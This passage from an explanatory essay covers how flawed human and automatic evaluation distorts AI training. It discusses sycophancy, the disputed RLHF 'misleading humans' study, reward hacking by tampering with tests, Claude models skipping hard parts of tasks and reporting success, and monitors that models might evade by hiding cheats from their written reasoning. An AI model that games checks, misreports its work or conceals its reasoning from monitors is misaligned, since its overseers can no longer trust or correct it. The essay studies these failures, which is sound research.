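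None of this measures mistakes by human evaluators, since the gold model is right by definition. Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is leaving out the gap between the labels and what people want. A larger reward model and more comparisons would not help with the wrong but persuasive outputs in the worked case, because the reward model there was already perfect.

### Training against faulty checkers

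Measuring the effect of evaluator error requires knowing the true quality of every output, which tasks with verifiable rewards make possible. In 2026, several groups deliberately corrupted a reliable automatic check, trained a model against the corrupted version, and scored the trained model with the original.

Random errors did surprisingly little harm in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026), which trained Qwen3 8B, a small open model, on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each. Each batch contained answers to one problem, and the main experiment inverted every test result in some randomly chosen batches. With correct tests, the model's final score was 0.890. It finished within one percentage point of that with up to 20% of batches inverted and about two points below with 30%, but did much worse from 40% upwards. This fits the formula, since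 an inverted batch reverses the training signal, so the average signal is multiplied by $1-2e$.

The title of Plesner and colleagues' paper overstates what the experiment can support. With only 90 validation problems and a few runs per setting, the true loss at 20% noise could be nearly three points. More importantly, they drew fresh noise each time a problem came up, so the model had no recurring mistake to exploit, and they say they did not model persistent blind spots.

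They also replaced the unit tests with AI judges, whose mistakes do recur. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the model's true score peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the judge's reward kept rising. These were single runs, but the second looks a lot like over-optimisation.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied recurring mistakes directly. They trained two small models to add decimal numbers, a task on which training with an accurate checker raises the share of correct answers from about 20% to 90%. Wrongly rejecting good answers only delayed learning, even in an extreme case where the checker rejected every answer in English. One model switched to Chinese. The other padded its answers with repeated English words, which got past the language detector, and went on to learn arithmetic.

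Accepting bad answers was worse. When the checker also accepted rough approximations, almost every answer earned a reward by about step 50, which left the models nothing to learn from, and progress stalled. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models opened with "Certainly!" and improved only partly. When the accepted word was "python", they wrote text that looked like code, made up its output, and ended with almost no correct answers.

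The collapse is worse than the worked case predicts. The "python" checker never rejected a correct answer, so $J$ could not fall below zero, and the formula for the optimum policy predicts a plateau at worst. The formula is probably wrong here because it assumes training can make each output more or less common independently of the others. A real policy learns habits that carry over between problems, and writing fake Python is easier to learn than adding decimals correctly.

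Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended mainly on how common the rewarded habit was at the start and whether answers showing it tended to be better or worse than average. The initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made strictly fewer mistakes than one that accepted them on both sides, but training with it produced worse models.

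Using the accurate checker on every tenth step mostly rescued the runs that had stalled, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step.

Planted flaws may exaggerate the danger. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) used test suites that were naturally too lenient and found that training did not amplify the errors on average, as the theory predicts when $J$ is positive. But nearly half of the reward the tests gave by mistake went to real bugs, concentrated on particular tasks, so training can teach bad habits on some tasks even when the average looks harmless.

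All of these experiments used arithmetic or programming, whereas most human evaluation is about explanations and advice. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) used a task slightly closer to explanation. The model had to explain a security policy's decision to allow or block an action by naming which of ten facts about the request had determined it. There are only 124,416 combinations of facts, so a computer can work out which facts determined each decision and score every explanation.

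Training on exact scores raised a 4-billion-parameter model from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. Arunkumar and colleagues then tried seven kinds of faulty verifier. One checked only that the facts the model named were enough to settle the decision, so it did not penalize irrelevant additions. In one run the model learned to name about eight facts, even where three would do. Its score from the faulty verifier reached 0.940 while its true score fell to 0.667.

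Other faults did little damage. A verifier that was missing one of the policy's rules gave many wrong scores but still ranked explanations in nearly the right order, and training against it worked about as well as training on exact scores. Random noise was in between. With a 5% chance of misreading whether the explanation had named each fact, the model reached a score of 0.821. At 15% and 30%, it ended below its starting score. Arunkumar and colleagues call this "dilution", which seems too mild a term. However, 15% is much more noise than it sounds, because a 15% chance of misreading each of ten facts means that at least one is misread in about 80% of explanations.

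They argue that a developer can predict the type of failure before training, from how often a verifier scores the worse of two outputs higher and whether its scores are generally too high or too low. For the same amount of misranking, verifiers that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage. When they repeated the experiment with different software and a second model, verifiers that scored too high were again more harmful. But the damage from padding shrank from about 0.22 to between 0.02 and 0.10, and they could not explain why. So this kind of test may help a developer choose between verifiers, but it can't yet show how much error is safe.

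### From automatic checks to people

The formula for the signal and the distinction between random and systematic error apply to human evaluators as well as to unit tests. The thresholds do not transfer to human evaluation, because these experiments used small models and narrow tasks, usually with one fault at a time. Neither 30% noise nor an accurate check on every tenth step is a safe setting for a developer who trains on human judgements of legal advice.

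An automatic checker also scores each new answer directly, whereas human judgement usually reaches the policy through a reward model. Fitting the reward model averages out much of the random error, but systematic errors remain, as they did in Wen and colleagues' imitation of their evaluators.

Human evaluators have an advantage over a fixed checker because they can learn to recognize a model's tricks. An evaluator would probably notice after a few hundred answers beginning "Certainly!", and the developer could then change the instructions. This helps only with tricks that people can see. When crowdworkers misjudge factual claims, they also seem to mostly approve false ones, which is more dangerous than rejecting true ones.

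In principle, a developer could limit the damage by stopping training early. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. They could see when the gold score began to fall, but a developer training a model on a hard-to-check task has no gold score to watch.

A developer can test the evaluators before training, using planted errors or pairs of outputs that experts have already ranked, but choosing the examples is difficult. Persuasively wrong outputs made up only 5% of outputs at the start of the worked case, so a test built from the starting model's typical mistakes would contain few of them. The policy may later produce others that nobody thought to include.

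## How training on approval makes outputs harder to judge

In the worked example of systematic error, the evaluator's error rate rose during training even though the evaluator's habits stayed the same. Wen and colleagues tried to measure such a rise in real people. Their study is probably the most direct evidence for the effect, but other researchers have since found serious faults in it.

### Two tasks and three rewards

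Both tasks had known answers, so every human verdict could be compared with the truth. The first used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000 words). The model chose one of two answers and wrote an argument for it. Three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answers beforehand. The second used APPS, a set of programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every official test (34 on average).

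Wen and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 to answer the questions and DeepSeek-Coder to write the programs. They first trained both models to imitate example answers, then used reinforcement learning with one of three rewards. For the questions, they used either a "task-specific" reward model, trained to imitate people's verdicts on similar arguments, or a "general" one, trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. For the programs, they used the stand-in reward based on each problem's two easiest tests.

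The evaluators were better paid than most crowdworkers. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could see the passage. They earned $3 for a right verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes per program, could run their own tests, and earned up to $9. A trial round had removed people who were careless or simply agreed with the model. No evaluator judged the same question twice or knew whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

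| Reward used in training | Approval | Correctness | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | up 6.0 points | little change | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general | up 9.4 points | little change | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | up 14.3 points | little change | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

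After training on the task-specific reward, the evaluators were less accurate than chance on the questions. When half the answers are right and evaluators err at rate $e$, the useful signal is $J = 1 - 2e$. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), which re-examined the study, reports that with the general reward about 52% of answers were correct before training and 50% after it. The signal therefore fell from about 0.18 to 0.04. If roughly half the answers were also right in the task-specific setting, the signal there fell from 0.14 to −0.17, and any further training on those evaluators' verdicts would have favoured wrong answers.

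The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 in each setting. This helps in the reading task because each question has only two options, so the model must have picked the same wrong answer both times, and the extra approval can only have come from a more convincing argument. But it also excludes every question where training changed whether the model answered correctly, and the rate across all wrong answers could be different.

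Evaluator carelessness doesn't explain the results. Evaluators used their full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model was trained. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% of question evaluators with the task-specific reward and 76% with the general one, and for nine of the ten programmers.

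The evaluators also reported how confident they were, but their confidence ratings for the programs are of little use because of how they were paid. An evaluator who had no idea whether a program worked would earn $5 on average by claiming certainty, but only $2 by admitting to being unsure.

### How the trained models won approval

Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained one did so more convincingly. When asked about open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong option with made-up statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree. It also quoted selectively from the passage and kept to one line of argument. The starting model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made it easier to see that its argument was unreliable.

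The trained model's programs contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list, than the starting model's. They were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on running tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the official tests, while the starting model's program passed 58% of the official tests.

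Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the evaluators' tests. A simpler explanation is that the reward favoured programs that pass easy tests, which are the kind people write when they have ten minutes.

In a control, the reward was true correctness, and evaluators judged the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose this time, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than before. The arguments for the reading answers became so unconvincing that evaluators often chose "not sure", because the reward had not encouraged good explanations. The control suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the damage.

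### Did the experiment leave anything else to learn?

Chandna and colleagues read the code and found that the reading task was nearly impossible as set up. The policy received only the opening of each story. They used GPT-4o to check these shortened stories, and it classified about 86–88% as lacking enough information to answer the questions. The reward model received the question, the options and the argument, but none of the story. The policy therefore usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise it, so training could improve little except persuasiveness.

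They repeated the training with the general reward, and again the reward rose while correctness slipped. They then gave both models the whole story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Correctness rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the story again but kept the other changes, correctness stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original decline therefore also depended on the older model or the way it was prompted.

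The study's first author said that the reward model had no access to the story because the human judges in an earlier experiment hadn't seen the whole story either. This defense has some merit. A person with three minutes can't read 4,000 words, so a reward model without the story is an exaggerated version of a hurried evaluator. Hiding the story from the policy is harder to defend. Few developers would train a model to answer questions about a document while giving it almost none of the text, although cutting long inputs may be common where computing power is scarce.

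The programming result holds up better. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code and could explain some of the loss of readability. But most descriptions were intact, and the control run, presumably under the same limits, improved correctness with much less harm to the evaluators' judgement. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model or repeat any of the human evaluations.

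The evidence still supports a narrower claim than the title *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* makes. People approved more of the wrong outputs after training, so a policy rewarded by an imitation of human evaluators can learn to exploit the real ones. The study doesn't show that ordinary RLHF usually has this effect. In the corrected version of the reading task, the policy could learn to answer correctly and mostly did that instead. This is reassuring for tasks that a model can learn to do well, but less so for tasks near the limit of its ability, where right answers are hard to find and a better argument for a wrong one may be easier to learn.

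The study has other limits. Its models were small and are now old, and no evaluator had more than ten minutes. The evaluators erred mostly because they were rushed, since people with unlimited time had established the right answers to the reading questions. A lawyer given a few hours might have caught nearly all of the invented evidence.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that approval rose while content got worse. RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%. On a benchmark called Marketplace, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and "paltering", which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. Paltering would be particularly hard for evaluators to catch, because each statement would pass a fact-check, but the increase in this language doesn't prove that evaluators became worse at spotting it.

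### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case in a deployed system is an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

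The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that this change, combined with others involving memory and fresher data, weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The other changes had each looked beneficial when tested separately. This was OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake, and it describes no test that isolates the effect of the thumbs-based reward. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

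Before launch, automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy, although people inside OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable user results and launched it.

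OpenAI had changed its mind about the update by Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring early use, user feedback and internal signals. That night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user metrics look good.

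One of OpenAI's planned fixes still relied on approval. The company said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which should help with flattery that becomes tiresome after a week. It would help much less with bad advice if the user never finds out the advice was bad.

### How much sycophancy comes from human feedback

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people prefer agreement and RLHF teaches models to provide it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this should happen. When a user states a false belief, mild optimisation makes the model agree more often if the reward model scores agreeing answers higher on average than correcting ones. They often found such gaps in their experiments. The effect is largest when the starting model is undecided, because if it almost never endorses the false belief, training has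 little agreement to amplify.

People have a fairly small preference for agreeable responses. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to score how agreeable the responses were in three sets of human comparisons. Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable response about 59% of the time in both Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, a set of crowdworkers' judgements published by Anthropic. In Community Alignment, a set designed to capture diverse values, the figure was 52%. Agreement was often the better answer because the user was right.

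The preference for agreeable responses was stronger than average when Chatbot Arena users made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In those cases, they preferred the more agreeable response 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The same gap was 3 points in HH-RLHF and slightly negative in Community Alignment. One possible reason is that Arena users are judging answers to their own questions. Someone who has just described a quarrel with their sister has a stake in the verdict, whereas a paid annotator reading about the quarrel doesn't. If so, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users are a riskier signal than ratings from contractors, although contractors have to guess what the user wanted.

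In theory, strong optimisation can turn even a 59% preference into near-uniform behaviour, but it is less clear whether this happens in practice. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using three benchmarks. Training on preferences raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the models had learned to imitate example answers.

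The largest increase after that stage was in the model OLMo 3, which became 11.7 points more likely to echo users' opinions during its final training. That training used verifiable rewards rather than approval.

These results don't entirely rule out human feedback as a cause. As Yang and colleagues point out, many of the example answers came from stronger models that had already gone through preference training. Human approval may therefore have influenced the new models indirectly. In all three model families, the preferred responses in the training data also activated an internal direction associated with sycophancy more strongly than the rejected ones did. And we can't tell from three small models what happens in a system like GPT-4o, whose developer doesn't publish the intermediate versions.

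Part of the disagreement is about what counts as sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Even before any post-training, every base model shifted towards an answer suggested in the question, and shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source. When the user objected without giving a reason, base models mostly kept their answer, but every post-trained version gave in more often than its base model. If the objection named another answer, most post-trained versions abandoned answers they had been sure of about as readily as ones they had been less sure of.

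This seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, whose base models abandoned correct answers in 59–78% of cases, more often than the same models did after learning from examples. But their test used free-form conversation with increasingly forceful rebuttals, some with citations, and base models may handle these badly for reasons other than sycophancy. The multiple-choice test is cleaner, but its post-training category includes imitation as well as preference training, so neither test can show that training on human approval makes models give in.

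Better feedback would therefore reduce sycophancy without removing it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found two further sources that involve no human evaluator at all. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points, which fits OpenAI's suspicion that memory sometimes made matters worse. AI judges can reward agreement too. When instructions to an AI judge stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness, a small model trained on its scores agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than one trained with those values played down. (The researchers had picked values that were likely to have this effect.)

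### Can developers keep repairing the signal?

OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days. An optimist could conclude that human evaluation will never reach a breakdown point, because when training exploits a weakness in the feedback, somebody notices and the developer repairs it. The optimist could add that repairs accumulate. Once OpenAI had tests for sycophancy, it could run them on every later model, which should make the same failure harder to repeat.

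The argument works well for failures like flattery. People can recognise these failures without special knowledge if they have some distance from the conversation, and ChatGPT has many users who might complain. People's quick clicks caused the problem, but they could judge the behaviour correctly once they thought about it, and this slower judgement corrected the problem.

However, the problem was harder to notice than the quick recovery suggests. The automatic evaluations and the user trial both missed it, and OpenAI overruled the testers who partly noticed it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training from the disputed reading experiment, their models each favored one letter, A or B, and gave it in about 98% of answers. The original starting model already answered B 88.5% of the time, which the original researchers didn't know. An evaluator who judges one answer at a time can't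 see such a pattern, but counting the letters would quickly reveal it.

Wen and colleagues warn that spot checks may not help developers, who are as easy to mislead as other evaluators. They also tried an automatic detector that reads a model's internal activity, but it did little better than chance on programs from the model trained for approval. A similar detector had almost perfectly recognised flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them.

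Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its starting level. To apply the penalty, a developer has to know which of the users' beliefs are false. This is easy for a mistaken sum or a well-known myth, but for a disputed diagnosis or a research hypothesis it requires the same judgement that the feedback lacked.

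The reply covers failures that someone eventually notices, though for some of these the delay matters. Suppose the tenant sends the landlord a letter with an invented legal citation. The landlord's solicitor looks it up, the tenant complains, and the developer learns that the evaluators have been approving invented citations. Many other tenants may have sent similar letters by then, but the developer can now fix the problem.

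Advice to a tenant in a deposit dispute on whether to mention photographs now or save them for court is harder to judge. If the tenant loses, nobody finds out whether the other choice would have won, and a tenant who settles for half the deposit may well click thumbs-up. The developer can compare thousands of these outcomes if the cases are similar and it learns the results. For advice on a company merger or a ten-year research programme, there are few comparable cases, and the result arrives long after the developer has replaced the model.

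Repeatedly fixing mistakes also makes a lack of complaints weaker evidence that the advice is good. Each round removes mistakes that people have found, so a growing share of the remaining mistakes are ones people miss.

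## What reasoning models changed

OpenAI traced its trouble with GPT-4o partly to a reward based on users' approval. By then, developers were also training models with rewards that don't depend on anyone's approval. They use such rewards mainly for reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (2025) made the approach widely known.

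### Training without an evaluator

A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as a known answer or a unit test. For a maths problem, the policy might write eight attempts. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and awards 1 or 0. Training then makes the above-average attempts more likely and the others less likely, commonly by giving attempt $i$ the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s},$$

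where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. If two attempts are right, each of them gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The weight applies to the working as well as the answer. The model therefore learns ways of working that tend to end in right answers, even though nobody has graded the working.

If all eight attempts fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts would succeed at least once in fewer than 1% of groups of eight. Verifiable rewards therefore mostly improve a model on problems it can already sometimes solve.

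To train a model on programming, developers need tasks with tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team makes them. The team starts with a past fix for a reported fault in a public project. It separates the fix from the tests that came with it, restores the project to its faulty state and asks the model to repair it. The tests must fail on the faulty version and pass on the original fix. A computer can then mark as many attempts as the developer can afford to run, whereas GDPval's professionals needed over an hour for one comparison.

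People still decide what counts as success, but they do it once per task instead of once per attempt. This saves a great deal of labour, but a bad test distorts training every time its task comes up.

### Does passing the test mean doing the task?

The Qwen team found many tasks whose tests didn't match their instructions. Some instructions were only a few words long or referred to private Slack discussions. Some tests checked a feature that the instructions never mentioned, or required the program to reproduce a typo. The team built an AI judge to filter out such tasks and compared it with human annotators. According to the annotators' labels, about a quarter of the tasks that the best version of the judge approved were still mismatched. Tasks that a model never solved were much more likely to be faulty, so some tasks seemed difficult because their tests were wrong.

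A matching test can still be too narrow. The evaluation group METR found that project maintainers would reject many of the programs that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a popular set of software problems. Maintainers also care whether the code is readable and whether it will cause problems later.

Much other work has no adequate test. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI systems that carry out research and covers how their results are checked. Some systems use strong checks, such as the proof assistant Lean, but those with the weakest checks often rely mainly on the model's own opinion. The developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry system, reported that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones.

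Even a physical experiment may need someone to interpret its results. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, synthesised dozens of inorganic compounds, but others later questioned how it had identified them. Of the 24 working systems Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had published code, but only 38% had published the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

The tenant's letter from earlier is mostly at the weak end too. A program could check whether the letter has the right address and cites a real statute, but not whether its tactics are sound.

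### Why a fixed check may stop working

*The Verification Horizon* argues that for AI systems that write software, checking a solution is becoming harder than producing one. This reverses the principle on which Leike based much of his optimism. According to the Qwen team, a training signal has to meet three requirements:

- *Scalable*: developers can produce it cheaply in the quantities that training needs.
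- *Faithful*: it reflects what the user wanted, not some narrow substitute.
- *Robust*: its verdicts stay sound on unusual inputs and while training optimises a policy against it.

The team thinks most existing training signals meet only two of three criteria: scalability, faithfulness to what the user wanted, and robustness to exploitation. Unit tests are scalable and fairly robust, but they cover little of what the user wanted. AI judges are scalable and faithful, but a stronger policy can exploit them. Expert review is faithful and robust, but too expensive to scale.

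That is generous to the experts, given how convincing Feldman and Karbasi at first found GPT-5's false proofs. Human review may need improvement as well as more funding.

The team's central claim is that no fixed reward can remain effective as the policy becomes more capable, so developers have to keep rebuilding the check. The team bases this on Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide every interesting question about what other programs do. However, the theorem applies equally to the work of weak and strong policies, so it rules out a perfect checker but doesn't show that checks become less effective as policies improve. Evidence for that has to come from experiments.

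In the main experiment, the team trained its Qwen-Turbo model to repair software, with unit tests as the reward. To close the obvious loopholes, the team had deleted later changes from each project's history and cut off internet access where the task didn't need it, but the model still found shortcuts. Among the analyzed attempts on training tasks, 72% of those that retrieved an existing solution passed, compared with 60% overall. Only 47% of attempts that tampered with the tests passed, perhaps because the model did this mostly when it was stuck.

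The team then added a monitor that read a log of each attempt, including the commands, the files opened and the websites visited. The monitor reduced an attempt's reward if it matched a pattern on a list of suspicious behaviors. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer searched recent attempts for new tricks, and the team added any recurring ones to the list. The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench. The last column is the sum of the other two columns.

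| Training | Passed, no shortcut detected | Passed, shortcut detected | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 40.22% | 28.57% | 68.79% |
| Tests and monitor | 60.53% | 0.56% | 61.09% |

The monitored model passed fewer tests in total, so a developer who looked only at test results would have chosen the other model, even though two out of five of its passes involved a detected shortcut.

The fall from 28.57% to 0.56% probably overstates the improvement, because the monitor that penalized shortcuts also counted them. If training taught the model a shortcut that wasn't on the monitor's list, passes that used it would count as clean. There may also be an error in the other direction, since some flagged attempts might have passed without the shortcut. An independent audit of the "clean" passes would show how large these errors are. The experiment is good evidence that this fixed reward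 failed and that updating it helped, but weaker evidence that every fixed reward must fail.

The same pattern appeared when the team trained models to build web pages. The policy learned to write longer and longer code when AI judges saw only the code and screenshots, but not when a judge received recordings of another program clicking through the page.

The team tried AI evaluators on complete programs written from a description and compared their scores with the results of the original project's tests. The best evaluator, Claude Opus 4.7, picked the best of up to four programs 70% of the time. Revised instructions raised a weaker evaluator's rate from 58% to 67%. Under the original instructions, its faults included grading code without running it, repairing the program before grading it, and explaining away failed tests.

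The team also went back to human judgement, collecting 125,528 working sessions between the company's senior software engineers and a coding assistant. An AI judge labelled each of the engineers' replies as approval, rejection or neither. Excluding the opening requests, 20% were rejections and only 3.5% were approvals. A model trained on these labels solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with 54.2% for ordinary imitation of the same sessions.

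The Qwen team calls users the most faithful verifiers, which is plausible when the users are senior engineers using a tool in their daily work. But engineers can reject only the faults they notice. Over half of the rejections concerned errors in carrying out the task, which tend to show up quickly. If an engineer misses a subtle flaw and moves on to the next request, the record looks much the same as if they had been satisfied.

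### Work that only looks finished

If training rewards work that passes an imperfect check, models may also produce such work in ordinary use. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks this is already happening. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), he describes giving long, difficult tasks to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models often stopped early, left out the trickier parts and reported success.

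In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks, so that he could interrupt them. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because they tested the old code. In its summary, the model wrote that the old versions remained for backward compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it answered that it had not.

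Cheating was most common on very hard tasks with no clean automatic grader. On some sets of these tasks, Greenblatt saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time. His impression is that models are improving faster at making hard-to-check work look good than at doing it.

He mainly blames the way developers grade hard-to-check tasks in training. If one attempt tries the difficult part and visibly fails, while another skips it without saying so, a grader who overlooks the omission will reward the second. Like the persuasively wrong output in the worked case, the second attempt misleads the grader, but it does so by leaving something out.

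The explanation fits the kind of work the models skipped, but Greenblatt's evidence can't establish it. He calls it a guess and says he often can't separate bad incentives from lack of ability. Opus 4.5 also tended to stop just before it filled its context window. Opus 4.6 has a context window five times as large, and incomplete work was much less of an obstacle with it. Greenblatt also uses the models in an unusual way, running them autonomously for long periods and pushing them close to their limits.

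Having a second AI review the work helps. With prompts and reviews tailored to his own tasks, Greenblatt resolved about 80% of one problem and half of a related one. But some write-ups misled the reviewer even when he had told it to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred.

He gives a 70% chance that, within a year, these faults will be greatly reduced or no longer among the main obstacles on comparable tasks, and a 45% chance that they will almost disappear. He expects similar behaviour to persist where checking is very hard and experts often disagree.

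Anthropic's own assessments are more favourable. In July 2026, it described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model so far on an automated audit of behaviour. Its monitoring found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or to use a service without permission, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. These results are mostly consistent with Greenblatt's account, because skipping half of a task and calling it finished isn't one of those behaviours, and the average over all completions includes many easy ones.

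Tests with impossible tasks measure something closer to his complaint. Anthropic gives its models coding problems that have no honest solution and counts how often they try to cheat the tests. All Things How reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 both did so 45% of the time. When Anthropic instructed the models not to cheat, the rate fell to 12.5% for Opus 4.7 and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. According to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated 37.5% of the time, or 20% when instructed not to.

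All of these rates are multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with 40 attempts each. If so, the warning clearly helped Opus 4.7, but the gap between 45% and 37.5% is only three attempts. Warnings don't always help. On impossible tasks that involved operating a graphical interface, Opus 4.6 cheated more often with a warning (31.6%) than without one (24.0%).

False reports of success matter more for RLHF than open cheating, because an evaluator may have little besides the model's report to judge by. Apollo Research, an AI safety group, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples.

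Cheating rates on tasks that are very hard but possible vary widely between models. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 combinations of model and software on 20 large software projects, each of which would take an expert between 40 and 400 hours. They ran each combination five times on each project, for a total of 1,300 runs, and searched the logs for cheating with the help of an AI judge. In 10.2% of runs, the model submitted work that contained a deliberate way around the tests. The rate was 26.0% for GPT-5.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.7, so a model that often cheats on impossible tasks may rarely cheat on possible ones.

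None of the 132 detected cheats earned a reward, because Desai and colleagues had built several layers of defence and had used another AI to attack the tests in advance. They note that their count would miss cheating that leaves no trace. Few hard-to-check tasks could have defences like these, since most of the layers depend on knowing what a correct program does.

### Reading the model's working

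Reasoning models also let evaluators see the working behind an answer. Suppose the letter to the landlord confidently sets a deadline of 30 days. The working might show that the model couldn't confirm the legal period and chose 30 days because it sounded firm. An evaluator who knows no tenancy law can recognize that as a problem.

An evaluator who reads the model's reasoning can therefore judge how the model reached its answer instead of having to judge the law, which is harder. This helps much less if the model's error is unintentional, because the reasoning will then be worded as confidently as the letter.

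Desai and colleagues summarise earlier research which found that inspecting a model's reasoning and actions catches reward hacks that checks on the final result miss, but that inspection works less well when training optimises against it. If a developer penalises reasoning that mentions a cheat, the model can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. Someone who reads only the reasoning can't tell which has happened.

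The Qwen team's monitor read the model's actions rather than its reasoning. A model can't download an existing fix without running a command to fetch it, so its actions are harder to disguise than its stated reasons. But a model writing a letter takes hardly any actions that a developer could log. When a model gives advice, its reasoning may be the only evidence available beyond the advice itself.

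Monitoring has had some success in practice. The Decoder reports that METR praised OpenAI for using internal monitoring to catch its GPT-5.6 Sol model cheating, and for disclosing the cheating. The model cheated so much that METR's estimate of the length of task it could complete was either 11 hours or 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

Written reasoning that contains nothing suspicious is harder to interpret. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol was far less likely than GPT-5.5 to write that it was being tested. The system card warns against treating this as reassuring, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. A model might recognise a test and adjust its behaviour without writing that it has done so. Clean reasoning is reassuring only if it is a reasonably complete record of what influenced the answer, which can't be established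 from the reasoning alone.

Evaluators may also lose the record of a model's reasoning. Greenblatt thinks models will probably do some of their reasoning in a form people can't read, or keep memories people can't inspect, before AI systems fully automate AI research. Evaluators would then have only the output and the log of actions to judge.

### Is the breakdown further off or closer?

Verifiable rewards could postpone the point at which human evaluation fails. Once a task has a sound automatic check, evaluators' mistakes no longer affect how each attempt is graded. A proof assistant, for example, applies the same rules to every proof, however capable the model that wrote it. Developers can also move the expert hours they save to tasks that still need people, and some of what a model learns from mathematics may carry over to those tasks.

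The opposite reading is that verifiable rewards make human evaluation fail sooner, because they make models more capable without making evaluators any better. In Leike's diagram, the line for AI ability moves ahead while the human line stays where it was. The tasks left for people are also harder to check, because developers automate the easy checks first.

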